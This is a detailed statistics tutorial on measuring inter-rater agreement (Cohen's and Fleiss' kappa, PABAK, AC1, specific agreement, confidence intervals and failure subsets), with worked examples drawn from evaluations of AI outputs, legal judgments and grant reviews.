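The scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, where it was a minor point. The abstract describes a general method for testing hypotheses about observers who sort cases into categories, with one example from clinical diagnosis, and does not mention the scale. Landis and Koch wanted consistent words for the kappas in that example, and they called the scale's divisions arbitrary. Help pages such as the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* now list the divisions without that background.

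Others have set stricter standards. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, says researchers should rely on their data only if agreement is at least 0.80, and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. In her 2012 guide to kappa for medical researchers, Mary McHugh kept nearly the same cut-offs as the 1977 scale but gave them harsher labels, because she considered the older wording too lenient for health research.

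| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | poor | none |
| 0.01–0.20 | slight | none |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair | minimal |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate | weak |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial | moderate |
| 0.81–0.90 | almost perfect | strong |
| Above 0.90 | almost perfect | almost perfect |

Some of McHugh's boundaries are 0.01 lower, so a kappa of exactly 0.80 is "strong". Dataset A's 0.69 is "moderate" on McHugh's scale and "substantial" on the other. By Krippendorff's rule, it is high enough only for tentative conclusions, and Dataset B's 0.63 is too low even for those.

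The same kappa value can mean different things in different studies. In the earlier example with a 0–2 scale, changing only the weights moved kappa from 0.55 to 0.67, and so from "moderate" to "substantial". James notes that not all researchers accept these bands, and cites Wong and colleagues (2021), who argue that fixed cut-offs are too rigid for subjective tasks. They would instead compare a study's agreement with the agreement found in a replication of the study.

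### The two paradoxes

The three tables below each have 200 outputs, and in each the raters match on 180 of them. Only the number of failures differs.

| | Both fail (*a*) | Only Rater 1 fails (*b*) | Only Rater 2 fails (*c*) | Both pass (*d*) | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Dataset A | 30 | 10 | 10 | 150 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
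| Rare failures | 5 | 10 | 10 | 175 | 0.86 | 0.28 |

In the rare-failures table, each rater fails 15 outputs (7.5%). Two raters who failed outputs at random at that rate would agree on 86.1% of them. Real raters can exceed that by at most 13.9 percentage points, and these two exceeded it by 3.9.

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa, which *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues, 2024) calls the prevalence effect and the bias effect. The prevalence effect is that kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, if nearly all outputs get the same grade. The fall from 0.80 to 0.28 in the table is an example.

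The bias effect means that Cohen's kappa is higher when raters differ in strictness than when their disagreements are split evenly. The earlier pair, who failed 80 and 20 of 200 outputs, had a kappa of 0.29. If their 60 disagreements had been split evenly, it would have been 0.20.

A little algebra puts both effects in one formula. With *N* items, let the prevalence index be (*a* − *d*) / *N* and the bias index be (*b* − *c*) / *N*. Then

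Cohen's kappa = (2 × raw agreement − 1 − prevalence index² + bias index²) / (1 − prevalence index² + bias index²).

When the prevalence and bias indices are both zero, kappa is 2 × raw agreement − 1. For a given raw agreement below 100%, kappa falls as the prevalence index moves away from zero and rises as the bias index does. In the rare-failures table the prevalence index is −0.85, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28.

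### PABAK, AC1 and specific agreement

Statisticians have proposed several replacements for kappa that avoid the fall. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin published in 1993, removes both effects by force. One replaces *a* and *d* with their average, replaces *b* and *c* with theirs, and computes Cohen's kappa on the new table. For rare failures, the new table has 90 in each agreeing cell and 10 in each disagreeing one, which is exactly the even-split table. PABAK is therefore 0.80. In general,

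PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1,

the same number as the coin-flip coefficient S from 1954.

Kilem Gwet's AC1 keeps the general kappa formula but changes chance agreement. Gwet assumed that a rater is either certain about an item, and then always right, or uncertain, and then guesses at random. Chance agreement arises only when at least one rater guesses. Since nobody can observe which grades were guesses, Gwet approximated their frequency from how evenly the grades divide between pass and fail. If *p* is the raters' pooled failure rate,

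chance agreement for AC1 = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

For rare failures, AC1's chance agreement is 2 × 0.075 × 0.925 = 0.139, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.139) / (1 − 0.139) = 0.88. Tian and colleagues point out that 2*p*(1 − *p*) is also the probability that two independent raters with failure rate *p* would disagree. Chance agreement in Scott's pi is one minus this probability, so AC1 rises under the conditions that make kappa fall.

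Specific agreement looks at one grade at a time:

specific agreement on failures = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

specific agreement on passes = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*)

Specific agreement on failures is the probability that, for a fail grade picked at random from all those the two raters gave, the other rater failed that output too. For rare failures it is 10 / 30 = 0.33, while agreement on passes is 350 / 370 = 0.95.

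| | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Specific agreement, failures | Specific agreement, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dataset A | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Rare failures | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The same idea works for more than two raters. In Dataset B, raters gave 62 failing grades. Comparing each one with the other two grades on the same output gives 124 comparisons. The other grade is also a fail in 88 of them, so specific agreement on failures is 88/124, or 0.71.

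Specific agreement on failures does not use *d* at all, which makes it suitable for tasks where nobody can count the joint passes. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had two experts in tax law list the legal issues in 20 Italian court judgments. One expert listed 47 issues and the other 37, and all 37 were also on the longer list. There is no number of issues that neither expert listed, so kappa has no value here. Specific agreement is 74 / 84 = 88%. (Machine-learning papers, including this one, call the same quantity F1.)

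### Is the fall in kappa a defect?

Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, argue that a good coefficient should give roughly the same result for a fixed level of agreement, whatever mix of items the raters get. They imagine three teams of three people guessing how many years of experience seven airline pilots have. One team meets mostly rookies and gives 20 scores of 1 and a single 2. Its Fleiss' kappa is −0.05, even though its scores are nearly unanimous. Another team meets a more varied group and disagrees about all seven pilots, yet gets the highest kappa of the three.

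Quarfoot and Levine found the same pattern in real data. Eight experts rated 12 geometry problems on 14 traits, each on a scale from 1 to 9. When scores were spread across the scale, as they were for difficulty, all the coefficients gave similar results. For authenticity, where most scores were bunched together, they ranged from 0.11 to 0.74. Quarfoot and Levine recommend AC2, which is AC1 with weights for near misses, or the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which equals PABAK when two raters give pass/fail grades.

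The case for kappa starts from what it computes. With pass/fail grades and two equally strict raters,

Cohen's kappa = (specific agreement on failures − failure rate) / (1 − failure rate).

For rare failures this is (0.333 − 0.075) / 0.925 = 0.28. If the two raters gave their fails at random, 7.5% of the fail grades would match, compared with the 33% that did. Kappa is therefore specific agreement on failures, corrected for chance. The same correction applied to passes also gives 0.28. On this reading, the low value is correct because the raters cannot find the same failures. The score for the nearly unanimous team of pilot-guessers is also fair, since its 21 grades give no evidence that its members could recognize an experienced pilot.

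PABAK and AC1 can hide that problem completely. Suppose the two raters each fail 10 of 200 outputs, but never the same one. Raw agreement is still 90%, PABAK is still 0.80, and AC1 is 0.89, its highest value so far. Cohen's kappa is −0.05. Tian and colleagues cite critics who object that PABAK only rescales raw agreement and doesn't adjust for chance.

Suppose two raters each grade 95% of good outputs and 95% of bad outputs correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They grade three sets of outputs with different true failure rates.

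| True failure rate | Raw agreement | PABAK | Cohen's kappa | Share of fail grades that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.61 | 68% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 28% |

The raters are equally skilled throughout, and PABAK stays constant, as Quarfoot and Levine would want, but the grades get worse. With a true failure rate of 2%, each rater fails 6.8% of outputs, and nearly three in four of those fails are mistakes. A developer who used these grades would overestimate the failure rate more than threefold and spend most of their time studying outputs with nothing wrong with them. The fall in kappa is a useful warning for people who evaluate AI models, because they usually need to know how far they can trust the grades on a particular set of outputs. In this example kappa reflects that, while PABAK reflects the raters' skill.

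Simulations have not settled which coefficient is best. In the earlier studies that Tian and colleagues review, Gwet's simulation supported AC1. Grant, Button and Snook favored Cohen's kappa and the phi correlation after comparing how closely coefficients followed the raters' ability to tell true cases from false ones. Xu and Lorber favored G, another name for PABAK. Each team chose its own standard for a good coefficient, and the dispute is over which standard to use.

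Kappa still has a weakness, because a low value can mean either that the raters are bad at finding failures or that the sample contains too few failures to test them well. Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting specific agreement on both grades alongside kappa. Publishing the four cells of the table would be even better.

### Two cases from 2026

Piccioli and colleagues also had their two experts score a language model's output. The model had broken the court judgments into legal issues and summarized each issue. Both experts scored the same 28 issues on scales from 1 to 5, and nearly every score was a 4 or a 5.

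| What the experts scored | Exact agreement | Kappa, quadratic weights | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue: level of generality | 64.3% | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Issue: legal language | 89.3% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Summary: form | 78.6% | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| Summary: completeness | 85.7% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Outcome of the issue | 100% | undefined | 1.00 |

The experts agreed more often on the form of the summaries than on generality, yet kappa is below zero for form and 0.48 for generality. Piccioli and colleagues call this a textbook case of the paradox. They write that kappa here "measures the rarity of disagreement rather than its substance", and they rely on AC2 instead.

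The published averages imply that one expert gave four summaries a 4 for form, the other gave two summaries a 4, and every other score was a 5. No summary got a 4 from both experts, so they matched on 22 of the 28. Since neither expert found a serious fault, the scores are decent evidence that the summaries were well written. But they provide no evidence that the experts could pick out the weaker summaries, which anyone using these scores to train or test an automatic judge would need.

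The AC2 of 0.98 is high in large part because of its weights. On a 1–5 scale with quadratic weights, a one-point difference counts as one-sixteenth of a full disagreement, so weighted agreement on form is 0.987 before any correction for chance. AC2 is at least 0.93 for everything the experts scored, including generality, where they differed on more than a third of the issues, so it is little help in finding the weak parts of the rubric.

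Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, met the paradox on a larger scale, though their raters were five language models, so their figures describe agreement between models and not between people. The models read 6,675 prompts from eight collections of malicious requests and decided whether each prompt asked for working code or only for knowledge. Fleiss' kappa for the whole set was 0.77. In four of the collections, however, almost every prompt asked for code:

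| Collection | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 0.989 | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 0.975 | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 0.925 | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 0.850 | −0.081 |
| CySecBench (mixed, for comparison) | 0.839 | 0.664 |

Young and Moody treat kappa as uninformative for the four one-sided collections and use raw agreement there. That is reasonable for MalwareBench, where the models hardly ever differed, but less clearly so for RedCode. All five models agreed on 100 of RedCode's 160 prompts, never choosing "knowledge", and on each of the other 60 a single model chose "knowledge" against the other four. If RedCode contains no prompts that ask only for knowledge, these 60 labels are scattered mistakes and the majority vote corrects them all, but if it does contain some, the majority vote mislabeled every one. Neither kappa nor raw agreement can show which is true, so someone would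 have to check the 60 prompts themselves.

### How uncertain is a kappa value?

A kappa from 50 outputs estimates the kappa the same raters would get on all outputs of that kind. A confidence interval gives the range of plausible values for it. The most flexible way to get one is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the graded items with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. Kappa is recomputed on the new sample, and the process is repeated several thousand times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Young and Moody did this 10,000 times and got an interval of 0.755 to 0.777 for their kappa of 0.77.

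For two raters with pass/fail grades there is also a formula. Tian and colleagues give a version by Bloch and Kraemer for Scott's pi, which equals Cohen's kappa when the raters are equally strict. With *N* items and pooled failure rate *p*,

variance = (1 − kappa) / *N* × [(1 − kappa)(1 − 2 × kappa) + kappa(2 − kappa) / (2*p*(1 − *p*))],

and the 95% interval is kappa ± 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The failure rate sits in a denominator, so rare failures widen the interval. The next table applies the formula to the three earlier tables, and then to smaller samples with the same proportions.

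| | Kappa | 200 items | 50 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.59 to 1.00 |
| Dataset A | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.81 | 0.43 to 0.94 | 0.36 to 1.00 |
| Rare failures | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 | −0.18 to 0.74 | −0.31 to 0.87 |

With 50 items and Dataset A's failure rate, the interval runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect". With 30 items and rare failures, it covers nearly everything from active disagreement to near-perfect agreement. The formula is only rough at that size, since each rater would give two or three fails, but a better method could not make up for the small sample. Adding raters helps less than one might hope. Quarfoot and Levine had eight raters but only 12 problems, and their standard errors were often around 0.2, which gives intervals of about ±0.4.

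Some papers report a p-value instead. James explains that a p-value only tests whether agreement differs from chance and doesn't show how precise the estimate is. With 200 items, the rare-failures table would easily pass this test (*p* < 0.001), although two-thirds of its fail grades have no match.

When failures are rare, kappa depends heavily on a few items. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. To validate the audit's automatic judge, Keough compared its pass/fail verdicts with a human consensus on 73 responses. The judge matched the consensus on 70 of them, for a kappa of 0.78. But people had marked only nine responses as sycophantic, and the judge identified six of those. If it had missed one more, kappa would have been 0.69. The bootstrap interval for kappa was 0.42 to 1.00.

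All these calculations assume that the items are independent, and in AI evaluations they often aren't. Researchers may collect answers to the same question from several models, or grade one output on several criteria. A confusing question will then cause disagreement on all of its answers at once. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (average items per task − 1) × correlation between items from the same task.

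Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. Keough's main dataset had 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, about 25 each, and the judge's sycophancy scores for responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.17. The design effect was 5.15, so the 8,830 responses carried about as much information as 1,700 independent ones, and the intervals Keough first computed were too narrow by a factor of 2.3. At the same correlation, 50 outputs from ten tasks would carry about as much information as 30 independent ones.

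The bootstrap can account for clustering if it resamples whole tasks instead of single items. Piccioli and colleagues resampled entire court judgments and got an interval of 79% to 98% for their 88% agreement on legal issues. Even a clustered interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of items, so with two raters it doesn't show how much a different pair would have agreed.

### Pooling rubric dimensions raises kappa

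When a rubric has several dimensions, pooling all the grades to compute a single kappa can give a higher figure than the average of the separate kappas. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) reports both. Five chemistry-AI researchers graded 30 outputs from ChatInvent, an AI assistant for drug discovery at AstraZeneca, on four dimensions with three grades each. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence. The average of the four is about 0.3, but the pooled kappa was 0.54.

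Granqvist and colleagues explain that differences between the dimensions contribute to the pooled kappa. As an extreme example, suppose two raters grade 100 outputs for completeness and clarity without reading them. Each rater randomly fails 90% of outputs on completeness and 10% on clarity. Within each dimension they agree on 82% of outputs, which is exactly what chance predicts, so both kappas are 0. When the grades are pooled, half are fails, so chance agreement drops to 50% while raw agreement stays at 82%. Kappa is then 0.64, which counts as "substantial" agreement, because both raters fail outputs far more often on completeness than on clarity.

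The remedy is to compute chance agreement separately for each dimension, then combine the dimensions as described earlier for outputs with several labels. In this example, raw agreement and chance agreement both average 0.82, so the combined kappa is 0, as it should be.

Pooling is easier to defend for Young and Moody's 0.77 than for the ChatInvent study. Young and Moody's models had to distinguish requests for code from requests for knowledge across the whole bank, so the differences between collections were part of what they had to detect. Nobody in the ChatInvent study had to distinguish a completeness grade from a clarity grade.

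The separate figures also show that agreement was low for different reasons. For relevancy and structural clarity, most raters never gave any output the lowest grade, and Granqvist and colleagues attribute the low kappas largely to this imbalance. For scope adherence, the raters read the rubric differently. One marked a single output of the 30 as below target, while another marked 13. A clearer definition might improve agreement on scope adherence, but relevancy and structural clarity need a sample with more bad outputs.

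### How a headline kappa shrank

The first version of Keough's audit reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 among the human raters and concluded that sycophancy was well defined. Keough later could not reproduce the figure from the released data and withdrew it. It seems to have come from an early draft in which three raters graded 18 responses, after Keough dropped a fourth rater who agreed with none of the others.

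The full panel had five raters, who gave 236 grades to 73 responses. It was not an independent group, as Keough was one of the five and three were family members. The recomputed values are all lower:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa, three selected raters (withdrawn) | 0.71 |
| Mean pairwise Cohen's kappa, pass/fail, nine of ten pairs | 0.58 |
| Mean pairwise Cohen's kappa, pass/fail, all ten pairs | 0.52 |
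| Fleiss' kappa, responses that all five raters graded | 0.31 |
| Mean pairwise Cohen's kappa, 1–5 sycophancy scores | 0.21 |

On the Landis and Koch scale, the same panel's agreement falls from "substantial" to "moderate" to "fair". Agreement was low partly because Keough had deliberately picked responses on which the automatic judge's votes were split.

The difference between 0.58 and 0.52 comes from one pair of raters, one of whom gave the same verdict on all 18 responses they shared. Keough calls kappa undefined for this pair and leaves it out of the higher figure. That is correct only if the other rater also gave that same verdict every time. If the other rater used both verdicts, raw agreement equals chance agreement, so kappa is 0 and the pair belongs in the average.

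## Why does agreement fall when only the failures are counted?

A developer who wants to fix a model cares mostly about its failures and may recompute agreement on those alone. The new figure is usually much lower, and kappa often drops to zero or below. Some of this fall is arithmetic and would happen with any raters. The rest may be real, because people can find bad outputs harder to grade than good ones. The rule for picking the failures determines how much of the fall is arithmetic.

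| Outputs counted | Number | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A, all | 200 | 90% | 0.69 (Cohen's) |
| Dataset A, at least one rater said fail | 50 | 60% | −0.25 (Cohen's) |
| Dataset A, Rater 1 said fail | 40 | 75% | 0 (Cohen's) |
| Dataset B, all | 100 | 88% | 0.63 (Fleiss') |
| Dataset B, majority said fail | 20 | 73% | −0.15 (Fleiss') |

Overall agreement mostly reflects agreement on passes when most outputs pass. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) point out in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that raw agreement is an average of specific agreement on failures and on passes, weighted by the raters' average failure and pass rates. For Dataset A, that is 0.20 × 75% + 0.80 × 93.75% = 90%. Specific agreement on failures weighs the 20 disagreements against 30 joint failures, while specific agreement on passes weighs the same 20 against 150 joint passes. Specific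 agreement is therefore lower for failures whenever the raters jointly fail fewer outputs than they jointly pass.

### At least one rater said fail

This rule keeps every output that either rater failed. In Dataset A it removes the 150 joint passes, so *d* = 0, and the raters match on 30 of the remaining 50 outputs. With *d* = 0, the pass/fail formula for kappa becomes

Cohen's kappa = −2*bc* / [(*a* + *b*)*b* + (*a* + *c*)*c*].

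This can't be positive. It is negative if each rater failed at least one output that the other passed, and 0 if only one of them did. For Dataset A it is −200 / 800 = −0.25.

The selection creates this result. An output that Rater 1 passed is in the subset only because Rater 2 failed it, so a pass from one rater guarantees a fail from the other. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, where picking cases that have at least one of two traits makes the traits look negatively related.

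Sahu and Demirtas (2024), in *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data*, give the lowest and highest kappa that two raters can reach with given failure rates. In the subset, each rater fails 40 of 50 outputs, so at least 30 outputs must be failed by both. Exactly 30 are, so the kappa of −0.25 is the lowest possible at those rates. Kappa is also at its minimum in any other subset that keeps only outputs at least one rater failed, because such a subset has no joint passes. Correlation is negative here too, since Sahu and Demirtas prove that with pass/fail grades, kappa is the ordinary correlation multiplied by a positive number. PABAK and AC1 stay positive, but they fall from 0.80 and 0.85 for the full dataset to 0.20 and 0.41 for these 50 outputs.

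The raw agreement of 60% is still informative. It is the Jaccard index, which Vanbelle and colleagues describe as agreement on positive results given that either rater reported one. The index equals *S* / (2 − *S*), where *S* is specific agreement on failures, so Dataset A's 60% is equivalent to its specific agreement of 75%. Vanbelle and colleagues also repeat a rule of thumb that at an index of 50% or below, the second rater does no better than a fair coin. This rule is too harsh for equally strict raters, because an index of 50% corresponds to specific agreement of 67%. Two in three fail grades then have a match, while a coin would match half of them.

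Kappa has a higher limit with three raters, because two raters who pass an output that the third failed still agree with each other. When only outputs with at least one fail grade are counted, Fleiss' kappa can approach 0.5 but never reach it. Dataset B has thirty such outputs. Raw agreement on them is again 60%, but Fleiss' kappa is 0.07.

### One named rater said fail

Researchers sometimes treat one rater as the reference, perhaps the most senior, and ask how many of that person's failures a colleague also caught. Rater 1 failed 40 outputs in Dataset A and Rater 2 failed 30 of them, so raw agreement is 75%. Because Rater 1 failed every output in this subset, chance agreement is 1 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.75. This equals raw agreement, so Cohen's kappa is 0. Kappa would also be 0 if Rater 2 had failed any other number of the 40 outputs, except all 40, when it is undefined. Scott's pi, which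 pools the two raters' grades, is −0.14.

The 75% has a weakness of its own, because it ignores outputs that only Rater 2 failed. A rater who failed everything would score 100%. A medical audit, *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026), contains a real case. Three raters decided which of ten listed indications for a catheter applied to each patient, making 1,170 decisions each. This is how two of them compared with the senior rater:

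| | Raw agreement | Share of the senior rater's endorsements also endorsed | Cohen's kappa | Specific agreement on endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 91.2% | 82% | 0.63 | 68% |
| Rater 2 | 94.0% | 75% | 0.71 | 74% |

The last column follows from the published percentages, which imply that the senior rater endorsed 133 indications. Rater 1 endorsed 109 of those and Rater 2 endorsed 100, so Rater 1 looks better on the senior rater's endorsements alone. But Rater 1 also endorsed about 79 indications that the senior rater did not, against about 37 for Rater 2. Rater 2 therefore has the higher specific agreement, which counts both kinds of error.

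### A majority of three said fail

With three raters, the failure subset is usually the set of outputs that at least two raters failed. Let *u* be the share of these outputs that all three failed. The rest have two fails and one pass.

1. Raters disagree on none of the pairs in a unanimous output and on two of the three pairs in a split one, so observed disagreement is 2(1 − *u*)/3.
2. One grade in three is a pass on the split outputs, and none are on the others. The pooled share of passes is (1 − *u*)/3 and the pooled share of fails is (2 + *u*)/3.
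3. Chance disagreement is twice the product of those shares, or 2(1 − *u*)(2 + *u*)/9.
4. Fleiss' kappa is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement, which is 1 − 3/(2 + *u*). Hence

Fleiss' kappa = −(1 − *u*) / (2 + *u*).

In Dataset B, all three raters failed 12 of the 20 majority failures, so *u* = 0.6. Raw agreement is 1 − 2(0.4)/3 = 73%, and kappa is −0.4/2.6 = −0.15. Kappa rises from −0.5 when none of the failures are unanimous toward 0 as *u* approaches 1, but it is never positive.

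The same formula applies to the outputs that the majority passed. All three raters passed 70 of those 80, so *u* = 0.875 and kappa is −0.04. Kappa is thus negative among both the majority failures and the majority passes, but 0.63 for the whole dataset. With five raters and a majority rule, kappa among the majority failures can be positive, but it is always below 0.25.

### An outside criterion identified the failures

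Researchers can sometimes identify failures without using the raters' grades, for example by checking an answer against a reference or running code through a test. All four cells of the table can then have entries, so kappa can be positive. But the raters have less variation to agree on, because every output in the subset is a failure.

Suppose each rater catches a true failure with probability *s*, and that one rater's mistakes are independent of the other's. Both catch it with probability *s*² and both miss it with probability (1 − *s*)², so

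raw agreement on true failures = *s*² + (1 − *s*)².

If each rater independently marks a share *s* of the failures as failing, raw agreement and chance agreement are both *s*² + (1 − *s*)², so kappa is 0. With *s* = 0.8, raw agreement on the failures is 68%. If the same raters grade good outputs correctly 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of those, and kappa is 0 there too.

For the two groups combined, with one true failure in every five outputs, raw agreement is 86% and Cohen's kappa is 0.56. That kappa comes entirely from the raters' ability to tell failures from passes, which cannot be measured on a sample of failures alone.

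The drop in agreement is an extreme case of the prevalence effect. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, calculated that kappa falls from 0.36 when half the cases are positive to 0.17 when 10% or 90% are, even though the raters correctly diagnose 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative cases throughout.

The assumption of independent mistakes is doubtful, however. Uebersax considered it plausible when a disorder is either present or absent, but not when cases range from mild to severe. If every positive case has a 0.7 chance of detection, two raters both detect 49% of them. If half the cases have a 0.5 chance and half have a 0.9 chance, the average is still 0.7, but both raters detect 53%. Kappa among the positive cases is then 0.19 instead of 0. In general, for two equally skilled raters,

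kappa among true failures = variance of the catch probability across failures / [*s*(1 − *s*)],

where *s* is now the average catch probability. Kappa within this kind of subset therefore measures how far raters find the same failures easy and the same ones hard. In all three rows below, each rater catches 80% of the failures:

| How raters catch the failures | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
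| Every failure has an 80% chance | 68% | 0 |
| Raters always catch 60% of them and toss a coin on the rest | 80% | 0.38 |
| Raters always catch 80% of them and never catch the rest | 100% | 1 |

The last row has perfect agreement because both raters miss the same failures. A high kappa on known failures therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the raters are good at catching them, so researchers should also report what share of the failures each rater caught. Tian and colleagues argue that raters who grade the same cases tend to make correlated decisions, and that the strength of the correlation depends on the raters' training and on unusual cases. They also argue that earlier simulation studies ignored this correlation.

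### Range restriction

Psychometricians call this loss of variation "range restriction". They measure inter-rater reliability with the ICC, which depends on how much the items differ. If the variance between items and the variance of the raters' errors are both 1, reliability is 0.50. Keeping only items of similar quality, with a variance of 0.25 between them, lowers reliability to 0.20, even though the raters are as accurate as before.

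*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) tested this on grant reviews. It responded to a 2018 study by Pier and colleagues, which found an inter-rater reliability of exactly zero for 25 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). All 25 had won funding, so they came from roughly the top 18% of proposals. Other authors had nevertheless cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

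Erosheva and colleagues analyzed two sets of reviews covering the full range of applications, 72 from the American Institute of Biological Sciences and 2,076 from the NIH. Reliability for a single reviewer was 0.37 in one set and 0.34 in the other. They ranked the applications by average score and recomputed reliability for only the top-ranked ones. The estimate was almost exactly zero until they included about 70% of the applications. When they started from the bottom instead, it began to rise once they included more than 40% to 45%.

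Those near-zero figures reflect both range restriction and the arithmetic of the majority rule, because Erosheva and colleagues ranked the applications by the same scores whose reliability they were measuring. Applications with nearly equal average scores can differ only in how much their reviewers disagreed. The statistical method also gives zero where the raw calculation would be negative. The 2018 study selected applications by an earlier panel's funding decisions, which are closer to an outside criterion. Formulas that correct for range restriction assume that reviewers' errors are equally large across the whole range, but Erosheva and colleagues found the most disagreement in the middle. They advise against estimating reliability from a restricted sample at all.

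Reliability can be low even when reviewers agree unusually closely. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four Norwegian research funders whose reviewers score applications from 1 to 7. Reviewers for the Foundation Dam agreed most closely, with scores differing from the application's average by 0.54 points. Yet Dam had the lowest single-reviewer reliability, 0.18, because its scores had the narrowest spread.

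The effect can also be small. In research studies where supervisors rated employees' job performance on scales with several questions, *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2019) attributes an average of 13% of the reduction in reliability to range restriction. It found no effect for ratings made for administrative purposes. The size of the effect depends on how much variation the selection removes, and selecting only failures removes a great deal.

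### What the raters contribute

Range restriction lowers kappa and the ICC, but it has no direct effect on raw agreement. The figures of 68% raw agreement on failures and 90.5% on passes assume that raters catch 80% of failures and recognize 95% of good outputs. If raters were equally accurate on both, and their mistakes were independent, raw agreement would be the same on both. When an outside criterion determines which outputs are failures, lower raw agreement on them therefore suggests that people really do grade them less consistently.

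One likely reason is that raters can more easily miss a real flaw than imagine one that isn't there. A rater has to find the flaw to fail an output correctly, but can pass a good output without noticing anything in particular. A rater who skims a long answer and passes it will be right if the answer is good and wrong if the last paragraph cites an invented source. Uebersax expected accuracy to differ between positive and negative cases but did not say which would be easier. Some failures are easy to see, such as an answer in the wrong language, and raters would rarely disagree about those.

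When most outputs are good, borderline outputs also tend to make up a larger share of the failures than of the passes. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution and the worst 20% of outputs deserve to fail. About 55% of the failures are then within half a standard deviation of the pass mark, compared with about 21% of the passes. This assumes that quality varies by degree. If failures are a separate population, such as programs that crash, few of them may be near the pass mark. The selection rule can also increase the share of borderline outputs among the failures. Keeping every output that at least one rater failed puts all 20 disputed outputs in Dataset A into the failure subset.

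Hesselberg and colleagues found that disagreement depended much more on the application than on the reviewer. Differences between applications accounted for 24.1% of the variation in disagreement, and stable differences between reviewers for only 3.1%. Another 55.2% was unexplained, which includes one-off reactions of a particular reviewer to a particular application. Training the strictest and most lenient raters would remove little disagreement of this kind.

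Raters can also notice the same flaw and weigh it differently. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a university course where instructors graded students' research proposals. One draft described broad goals but never stated a clear research question. Two instructors saw the problem, but one gave the draft 1 point out of 2 for its research question and the other gave it 0. They agree that the draft failed if the pass mark is 2, but disagree if it is 1.

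Subject specialists do not necessarily agree more than other reviewers. In the Norwegian data, their reviews showed about 15% more disagreement than other reviews. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more issues on which informed people differ, though specialists may also have reviewed the most complex applications.

The remedy for a disagreement depends on whether a rater missed the flaw or the raters weighed it differently. A checklist or more time per output helps with missed flaws. If raters see the same flaw but disagree about how serious it is, the rubric needs a rule about severity. The grades alone don't show which happened, but a sentence of justification from each rater usually does. Zyska and colleagues added written justifications for most scores in the second year of their dataset.

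### What to report for a failure subset

As with kappa, researchers should report specific agreement on failures and on passes, computed from all the outputs. They should also publish the four cells of the table if there are two raters, so that readers can work out the result for any rule that uses the two raters' grades. With three or more raters, the equivalent is a count of outputs for each combination of grades.

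Specific agreement still depends on how common failures are. For the earlier pair of raters with 95% accuracy, specific agreement on failures is 90.5% if half the outputs are bad but 30% if 2% are. Reports of specific agreement should therefore include the failure rate, along with a confidence interval because the number of failures is often small. Vanbelle and colleagues use a teaching example in which five obstetricians each classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Specific agreement on abnormal recordings is 66%, with a confidence interval from 47% to 86%.

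That 66% comes from adding the counts for all pairs of raters before dividing. Averaging each pair's figure gives 69%. The two methods differ because one obstetrician called 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others called 30% to 45% abnormal. Without that obstetrician, both methods give 83%. Papers with more than two raters should state which method they used.

Anyone who reports agreement within a failure subset should state how the outputs were selected and how many there are. Without the selection rule, readers can't tell whether a kappa of −0.15 means that raters contradicted each other or only that the outputs were selected by majority vote.

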